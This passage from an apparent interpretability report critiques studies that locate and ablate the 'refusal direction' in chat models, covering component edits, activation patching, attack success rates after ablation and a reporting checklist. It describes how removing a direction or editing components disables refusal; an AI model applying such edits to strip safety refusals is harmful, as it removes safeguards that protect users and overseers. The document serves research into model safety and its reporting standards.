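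The smaller edit also lowered benchmark scores less. In Phi-4-mini, editing all the earlier components lowered the MMLU score by 22.4 points and the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 28.1. The smaller edit lowered neither by more than two points. But it also used only about half of the vector's coordinates, so the choice of components may not account for the whole improvement.

### Why a sufficient set may not be the only one

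If editing one set of components removes refusal, editing many other sets may remove it too. Suppose a model has 30 components, of which ten write equal amounts of the refusal direction and the other 20 write none. The model stops refusing once an edit covers any eight of the ten.

Editing any eight of the ten components removes refusal, so 45 different sets work. Editing only the 22 components outside such a set never removes it. If a researcher edits all 30 components and then leaves one out, refusal doesn't return, because the edit still covers at least nine of the ten. Once the search has reduced the set to eight, leaving out any one of them brings refusal back.

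Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they left out one component at a time at the start of the second stage, the success rate hardly changed in any of the four models, but after pruning, some components looked like bottlenecks. A component can therefore be essential to a pruned set without being essential to the model's refusals.

The searches with random tie-breaking support this reading. In Phi-4-mini, only eight components appeared every time, and nine others appeared in only some versions. The eight are better candidates for a special role than the full list from any one search.

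Siu and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their components are sufficient. They interpret these components as showing where the model assembles the direction. That account is incomplete because the components they kept contribute only 50 to 63% of the direction, and the rest comes from components that the search dropped.

The search also couldn't select components at or after the chosen layer. In Gemma-2 2B that was layer 13, so the list had to end at layer 12. Layer 13 was chosen by a sweep, and any arbitrariness in that choice also affects the map of components.

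### Tracing the effect with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation carries a particular effect. A researcher runs a model twice under different conditions, copies one activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. If $m$ is a score for the output, the effect of the copied activation is

$$m(\text{run with the copied activation}) - m(\text{run without it})$$

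Cheng and colleagues used this idea to trace how an added or subtracted vector changes a reply. They compared steered and unsteered runs and scored every connection between components with a fast approximation of patching. To check a set of connections $C$, they steered the model, reset all the other connections to their unsteered values, and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

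If the score is -2 without steering, 3 with full steering and 2.25 with only the selected connections, faithfulness is 4.25/5, or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues reached this level with 8 to 11% of the connections in three models. The remaining connections had faithfulness near zero.

This analysis covered only the layers from the steering layer onwards, which in Gemma-2 2B means layer 15 and later, so its apparent support for localization is limited. Siu and colleagues' components in the same model all come from layers 4 to 12. Both studies found that a small part of the network accounts for most of the effect, but the two parts don't overlap. Neither study could have found the other's components, because Siu and colleagues examined only layers before their edit, and this analysis examined only layers from its edit onwards.

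Cheng and colleagues' map also describes steering, not ordinary refusal. They used only prompts where steering changed the reply, and an added vector may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To study ordinary refusal, researchers could patch activations between a request that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers, without steering either run.

### Maps that disagree

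Other methods point to different parts of the same model. In Llama-3.1 8B, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) selected the 20% of MLP output channels with the highest attribution scores for refusal. These were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, with few in the middle layers, where sweeps usually find the best vector.

Both findings could be right. Early layers might build the signal, the residual stream might carry it through the middle layers, and the last layer might turn it into words. The middle layers would then be a good place to extract the direction even though they do little of the relevant computation. This is only one possible explanation, and a high score in layer 31 might just reflect control over the first word of the response.

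Small parts of the MLPs can also have large effects on refusal. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating 0.1% of MLP activations lowered refusal rates by 32 to 85 percentage points in eight models. In the four Llama models, refusal rates fell by an average of 54 points, but StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of only 6%. Many of the replies apparently stopped matching the definition of a refusal without becoming much more compliant, so the result is weaker evidence that these activations control refusal than the drop in refusal rates suggests.

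Some models may have no refusal direction to localize. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20B, ablating a direction extracted at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent compliance. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

These figures conflict with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who got a mean compliance score of 0.562 from the same model after ablating their end-of-prompt direction. The prompts and scoring differed, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. If the 4% figure is typical, the best extraction site in GPT-OSS-20B gives almost no evidence of where refusal happens, although a sweep could still rank the candidates.

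### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2 9B

Choosing a single best layer can also hide differences between kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as its system prompt. They found one direction separating harmful requests from neutral questions and another separating questions about the model from neutral questions. In Gemma-2 9B, these two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 at layer 20.

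They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into many separate features. For each kind of prompt, they removed the 250 most relevant features at one layer and had a judge model rate compliance from 0 to 5. The table gives the average change:

| Layer | Harmful requests, after removing harm features | Questions about the model, after removing self-reference features |
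|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

The harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear one at layers 20 and 31. The self-reference features already had some effect at layer 9, and it stayed fairly constant across the later layers. At layer 31, removing the harm features also raised compliance by 0.65 on questions about the model. Khindkar and Povarova favour an explanation with two separate mechanisms over one in which two detectors feed a shared refusal stage.

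The evidence for the harm features is reasonably good, since the 95% intervals at layers 20 and 31 exclude zero. The evidence for the self-reference profile is much weaker, and its interval at layer 20 runs from -0.15 to +0.55. The comparison covers only three of 42 layers, with 10 to 20 prompts per category. Each layer also needs its own set of features, so some of the variation between layers may come from how well those features capture refusal.

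The measured effect also depends on what counts as refusal. At layer 20, removing the self-reference features cut the refusal rate from 100% to 35%, as measured by a phrase-based classifier. Compliance as scored by the judge changed little because many formal refusals had become evasive answers.

Khindkar and Povarova's steering results suggest another reason a search may select a middle layer. They added the harm direction at layers 20, 25, 28 and 31, and only layer 20 gave coherent replies at every strength they tried. A layer can therefore do well in a search partly because the model's replies stay coherent after an edit there.

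### Successful edits elsewhere in the network

The same problem came up earlier in research on factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer that seems to store a fact is the best layer to edit. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer predicted the answer, restored the activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They then edited an MLP layer to change the fact and measured how well the edit worked.

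The correlation between tracing and editing success was -0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Editing was more than 96% successful on average at every layer tested except the last, including layers that didn't seem to store the fact.

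Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information held at others. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, and that a successful edit may not confirm where the information is held. They studied facts in GPT-J, which differ greatly from refusal in a chat model, but the same reasoning applies. A vector that overrides refusal at layer 12 doesn't have to act where the model would otherwise have computed whether to refuse.

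In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They edited the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads where a classifier best separated true answers from false ones. Difference-in-means edits worked far better on these heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did just as well. Editing a single randomly chosen head matched fine-tuning the whole model for five of the 24 heads tested, and none of those five had high classifier accuracy.

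The original advantage probably arose because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the edits. Refusal sweeps also use the same activations for both choosing and editing. A site can rank low because difference-in-means gives a poor vector there, even if another vector would work well. Similarly, Siu and colleagues removed one direction from every component, so the components they dropped might do better with directions of their own.

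Trained edits may create a mechanism for the behaviour that the model doesn't normally use. Although they can show that more than one site can control a behaviour, they can't identify the site that normally does.

### When other components compensate

Leave-one-out tests remove one component at a time and seem like the natural way to find out which ones are necessary. They can fail when other components take over. Suppose that component A normally adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal. Component B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2.5 when A is missing:

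| Removed | Fall in the log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0 |
| A and B | 3 |

If two components can each make up for the loss of the other, testing them separately would make both look unimportant. Researchers have found this kind of self-repair in several settings outside refusal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews the evidence, including backup attention heads that become active when the main ones are removed and layers that make up for the loss of earlier ones.

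Researchers can check whether later components compensate for an ablated one by measuring how much each writes along the refusal direction before and after the ablation. If some write more afterwards, researchers should remove them together with the original component. They should also try both zero and an average as the replacement value, because setting an activation to zero can push it far outside its normal range, whereas an average may be a much milder change.

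### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Test that can support it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 gives the best vector | Remove every candidate at the same layers and positions | Where the model uses the direction |
| The model uses the direction at layers 14 to 17 | Keep the vector fixed and ablate it only at those layers, only before them and only after them | Whether other directions carry the decision elsewhere |
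| The direction matters at the template tokens | Ablate it only at those tokens, then only at the others | Whether other information at those tokens matters |
| An activation carries the difference between refusing and answering | Patch it between closely matched requests | Whether other activations carry the same difference |
| A set of components is sufficient to remove refusal | Edit only that set, then its complement and random sets of the same size | Whether other sets would also work |
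| A component is necessary for refusal | Remove it alone from the unmodified model and check that replies stay coherent | Whether backups hide its role |
| Later layers compensate | Compare what they write before and after an ablation, then remove them too | Compensation along directions that nobody measured |
| Only one site can control refusal | Train the best edit for many sites, including random ones | Which site the model normally uses |

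To claim that layer 12 determines whether Llama-3.1 8B refuses, a researcher would need several results together. Ablating the direction at layer 12 alone should remove refusal, but ablating it only at later layers should not. Patching activations at layer 12 should make the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, while patching the same positions at earlier layers should have much less effect.

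## What to report so that results can be compared

Two papers that both report "layer 12, position -5" may have used different vectors, taken from different tokens and chosen by different rules. Readers can tell only if both papers give enough detail. This checklist gives one reason for each item:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, chat template and system prompt | All three affect the activations, and model names are easy to confuse |
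| Layer numbering, and the exact point in the layer | The same vector can have three different layer numbers |
| Position, by token as well as number | The same number can refer to different tokens |
| Every site in the candidate grid, and every exclusion | A search can't find a site outside its own range |
| Prompt sources, filters and splits | Prompts that helped choose a site overstate its effect |
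| Selection rule, thresholds and tie-breaking | The same scores can produce different winners |
| Scores for every candidate | They show whether the winner stands out |
| Runner-up sites, their effects and their cosine with the winner | A runner-up may be nearly the same vector or a very different one |
| How often each site wins when the search is repeated on resampled prompts | This shows how much the choice depends on the prompts |
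| Intervention site | Ablation at one layer can have a much smaller effect than ablation everywhere |
| The main conclusion, recomputed at several near-best sites | A conclusion that holds at only one of them may depend on a lucky choice |

### Models, system prompts and filters

Even careful papers can be unclear about which model they used. In the COSMIC paper, Siu and colleagues write that they included "Gemma-9B-IT" to compare their method with manual selection, but they report that comparison for Gemma 7B. They also test Gemma-2 9B, so a reader could easily look up the wrong row. Giving the full name of the released model each time would prevent this.

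The system prompt can matter even more. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B and measured an attack success rate of 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without one. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Across 12 system prompt settings, the rate had a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points for Llama-2 7B and 5.9 for Qwen 7B. Two studies could therefore use the same Llama-2 direction and report success rates more than 50 points apart if only one used the default system prompt.

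A study should report how many prompts each filter removed, because filtering changes both the number of prompts behind the scores and what those prompts can show. Arditi and colleagues removed harmful validation and test prompts with a refusal metric below 0, and harmless ones with a metric above 0. This makes sense for measuring how far ablation reduces refusal, because the model was likely to refuse each remaining harmful prompt before ablation. But it also removes the harmful prompts that the model answers, which help to distinguish harm from refusal.

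### Counting completed layers

The simplest way to avoid indexing problems is to report how many layers had written to the residual stream before extraction. Arditi and colleagues' Llama-3 8B vector comes after 12 completed layers, whether researchers call the site layer 11, 12 or 13. If the vector comes from between attention and the MLP, researchers can add that the next layer's attention had also run.

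An equation or a line of code helps readers check the wording. In their 2026 component study, Siu and colleagues define $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ as the residual stream "after layer $l$". But in their equations, $\mathbf{x}_i^{(0)}$ is the token embedding and layer 0 takes it as input, so $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$. Someone who followed the wording would extract the vector one layer too late. They say elsewhere that they intervene at the input of the chosen layer, which confirms the indexing in the equations.

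### When relative depth is a fair scale

Relative depth is the number of completed layers divided by the total. It allows rough comparisons between models with different numbers of layers, such as whether the best site is in the first or second half of each network. The studies being compared should use the same selection rule and search the same range of depths.

Small differences in relative depth don't mean much, because the size of one layer varies:

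| Model | Number of layers | Relative depth of one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 0.013 |

A difference of 0.05 in relative depth is less than one layer in Gemma 2B but four layers in Llama-3 70B. It's better to compare the ranges of the near-best sites. If the range is 0.31 to 0.44 in one model and 0.38 to 0.50 in another, there is little evidence that the best depth differs.

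For two versions of the same model, the number of completed layers is more precise than relative depth and just as easy to compare. Relative depth is also a poor way to choose a site in a new model, because layers at the same relative depth in different networks don't necessarily have the same function. The three Llama-2 models showed this problem.

### Why "position -5" needs a token name

Researchers count positions back from the end of the prompt, so adding tokens to the template changes the position number of every earlier token. The table shows the last five tokens in four templates. The last column is the template Du and colleagues wrote for the Llama-3.1 8B base model. The Qwen3 and base-model columns assume each line break, marker, word or colon is one token.

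| Position | Llama-3 | Gemma | Qwen3 with an empty reasoning block | Base-model template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | end-of-turn marker | end-of-turn marker | line break after "assistant" | second-to-last token of the request |
| -4 | header-opening marker | line break | marker that opens the reasoning | last token of the request |
| -3 | "assistant" | start-of-turn marker | double line break | line break |
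| -2 | header-closing marker | "model" | marker that closes the reasoning | "Assistant" |
| -1 | double line break | line break | double line break | colon |

Position -5 is the end-of-turn marker in Llama-3 and Gemma. The base-model template adds only three tokens after the request, so position -5 falls within the request and the token there varies from prompt to prompt. In Qwen3, the end-of-turn marker is at -5 when the template has no reasoning block and at -9 when it adds an empty one, so the same token in the same model can have different position numbers.

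Templates of the same length can also have different tokens at the same position. Llama-3 and Gemma both have five post-instruction tokens, but the next speaker's name is at position -3 in Llama-3 and -2 in Gemma.

A clear label, such as "end-of-turn marker, -5 of 5", gives the token's function, its position and the length of the template. Readers can then compare tokens with the same function across studies. A matching token doesn't always exist. For example, Llama-2's template has no token that names the next speaker. Even tokens with the same function may carry different information if one model has processed more of the template by that point.

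Names for token positions also need care, because the same name can refer to different positions. The COSMIC paper and the 2026 component study both use "last instruction token" for what is apparently position -1. Zhao and colleagues used it for the final token of the user's request, where activations mostly tracked harm instead of refusal. A reader who took the phrase literally could extract a vector for a different concept.

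### Fixing the position before the search

A study can choose one token position in advance instead of searching over several. This leaves fewer candidates, so the result depends less on luck. Siu and colleagues (2026), for example, used only position -1 because it "most directly captures the model's state prior to response generation".

They also say that an appendix justifies this choice against alternative extraction methods, but the appendix shows only the layer sweep at -1. The paper therefore gives a reason for the position but no comparison to support it. Researchers who fix the position should record their rule for choosing it before computing any vectors. The rule should identify the token by its function so that it still applies when the template changes.

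### Publishing the whole search

A complete record of the original Llama-3 8B sweep would contain 15,360 numbers, one for each run of the model. At eight bytes each, they would take up about 120 kilobytes. The file wouldn't need to include the model's replies.

With such a file, other researchers could change a threshold, rank the candidates by another score, or repeat the selection on resampled validation prompts without running the model. Releasing code is also valuable, but recreating these numbers from code takes suitable hardware and a compatible software version. (Siu and colleagues left first-generation Qwen models out of the COSMIC tests partly because of incompatible package versions.)

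Researchers should record why they excluded each candidate. Otherwise, a blank cell at layer 28 could mean either that the vector damaged the model or that the depth limit ruled it out. They should also flag candidates from the start of the first layer, because scaling their rounding error to unit length could produce an arbitrary direction.

Ties are unlikely when the score is an average of log-odds, but common when it is a success rate. With 32 prompts, for example, a success rate can take only 33 values. Many software functions return the first maximum they find, so they would select the earliest of several tied layers by default. A study should set a tie-breaking rule in advance and list any sites that tied.

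A study can publish the cosine similarity between every pair of candidate directions, which is 12,720 values for 160 candidates. The main text could report only the selected direction's similarity to the best direction from a neighbouring layer and to the best direction from another token position. These two values would show whether the near-best sites give roughly the same direction.

### Repeating the conclusion at other sites

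Testing the next-best vectors on new prompts shows whether they remove refusal as effectively as the selected one. But many papers use the selected vector to reach a further conclusion, which needs to be tested separately.

Suppose a study compares a base model with its chat version and finds a cosine of 0.10 between their refusal directions. If the search picked different token positions in the two models, that difference might explain the low cosine. The researchers could recompute the cosine with both vectors taken from the last token before the reply, then with both from the last token of the request. Cosines of 0.12 and 0.09 would support the claim that training changed the direction, while 0.70 and 0.65 would suggest that much of the original difference came from using different token positions.

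Researchers should set the rule for choosing near-best sites in advance, so that they can't pick only the sites that support their conclusion. If the data can't distinguish the best site from many others, it is reasonable to test at least the best site overall, the best at a neighbouring layer and the best at another token position. The study should report all three results separately, because an average could hide a disagreement between them.

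Repeating the procedure at other layers can take a lot of compute. In the 2026 component study, the search for important components took 354 to 446 evaluations per model, each lasting one to four minutes. The whole procedure took 8 to 9 hours for the smaller models and about 23 hours for Mistral Small 3.2. Repeating it at two more layers would roughly triple the total time, to about 69 hours for Mistral. A team with limited compute could run this check on only its smallest model and report that limitation.

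### How published papers compare

This table applies the checklist to the text and appendices of three papers. "Not found" means the item didn't turn up there, but released code may still contain it.

| Item | Arditi and colleagues | Siu and colleagues, COSMIC | Siu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and template | Stated | Partly stated: one model name is inconsistent, templates not found | Partly stated: exact model names, templates not found |
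| Layer numbering and point in the layer | Stated | Stated | Partly stated: wording and equations differ by one layer |
| Position named by token | Partly stated: numbers, plus templates to decode them | Partly stated: numbers only | Partly stated: one token, but under two names |
| Candidate grid and exclusions | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Prompt sources and splits | Stated | Stated | Partly stated: conflicting accounts of the test set |
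| Selection rule and thresholds | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Tie-breaking between sites | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Scores for every candidate | Partly stated: 1 of 13 models | Partly stated: one model with one edit | Stated: plots for all four models |
| Cosine between winner and runners-up | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Wins under resampling | Not found | Not found | Not found |
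| Intervention site | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Conclusion at near-best sites | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Code | Released | Released | Released, with raw results |

All three papers explain how they chose their sites. Arditi and colleagues published the selected site and its three scores for every model, along with the refusal tokens and chat templates. The COSMIC paper lists the selected site for each combination of model, selection rule and edit. Without those tables, this report could not have made many of its comparisons between studies.

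The three papers mainly lack evidence about the other candidates. None shows how often repeating the selection would choose the same candidate, or whether the next-best candidates point in the same direction. The third paper comes closest, but it runs its component search at only one layer per model.

Two more papers have reporting practices worth copying. Du and colleagues name the exact base, fine-tuned and instruct models, identify the public datasets used for fine-tuning, and give the selected site for each model version. However, they label positions by number, so readers can't tell that -4 and -1 are in different parts of the prompt. They also define activations as the representation "at layer $l$", which could mean the start or the end of the layer. The SteeringSafety benchmark specifies its layer grid, so readers can tell which layers it never tested.

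### A model report entry

A study can fit most of the checklist into one entry and put the full scores in a supplement. This example is invented:

> The team extracted difference-in-means directions from Example-8B-Chat v1.2 (32 layers), using its default template and no system prompt. Layer numbers count completed layers. The search covered layers 1–25 and all five post-instruction tokens, using 256 training and 128 validation prompts each for harmful (AdvBench) and harmless (Alpaca) requests, unfiltered. The team selected the direction with the lowest bypass score among those with an induce score above 0 and KL divergence below 0.1; there were no ties. This direction came from layer 12 at the end-of-turn marker (position -5, the first of the five tokens) and was selected in 46% of 1,000 resampled searches. The runners-up were layer 11 at the same token (31%; cosine similarity to the selected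 direction 0.95) and layer 11 at the final line break (14%; 0.40). Ablating each direction at every layer and position raised attack success on 159 HarmBench test prompts from 3% to 86%, 85% and 83% respectively, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The supplement lists all 125 candidates' scores.

The main conclusion, that removing one direction greatly reduces refusal, holds at all three sites. The entry also shows that the model has at least two quite different directions whose removal has this effect, since ablating the selected direction would remove only about 16% of the third direction.

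A weaker entry for the same study might read:

Following previous work, the team extracted the refusal direction from layer 12, token position -5 of Example-8B. Ablating it raised the attack success rate to 86%, which shows that the model's middle layers determine whether it refuses.

This version leaves several gaps:

- "Example-8B" could be the base model or the chat model, and the entry gives no template or system prompt.
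- "Layer 12" could mean 11, 12 or 13 completed layers.
- "Position -5" could be a template token or part of the request.
- "Following previous work" doesn't specify the candidate grid, the thresholds or the prompts.
- The 86% has no baseline, judge or prompt source, and could come from the same prompts that selected the site.
- The entry doesn't say where the team ablated the direction.
- It mentions no runners-up or resampling, so "the refusal direction" sounds like the only one.
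- The claim about the middle layers doesn't follow, because the team ablated the direction at every layer.
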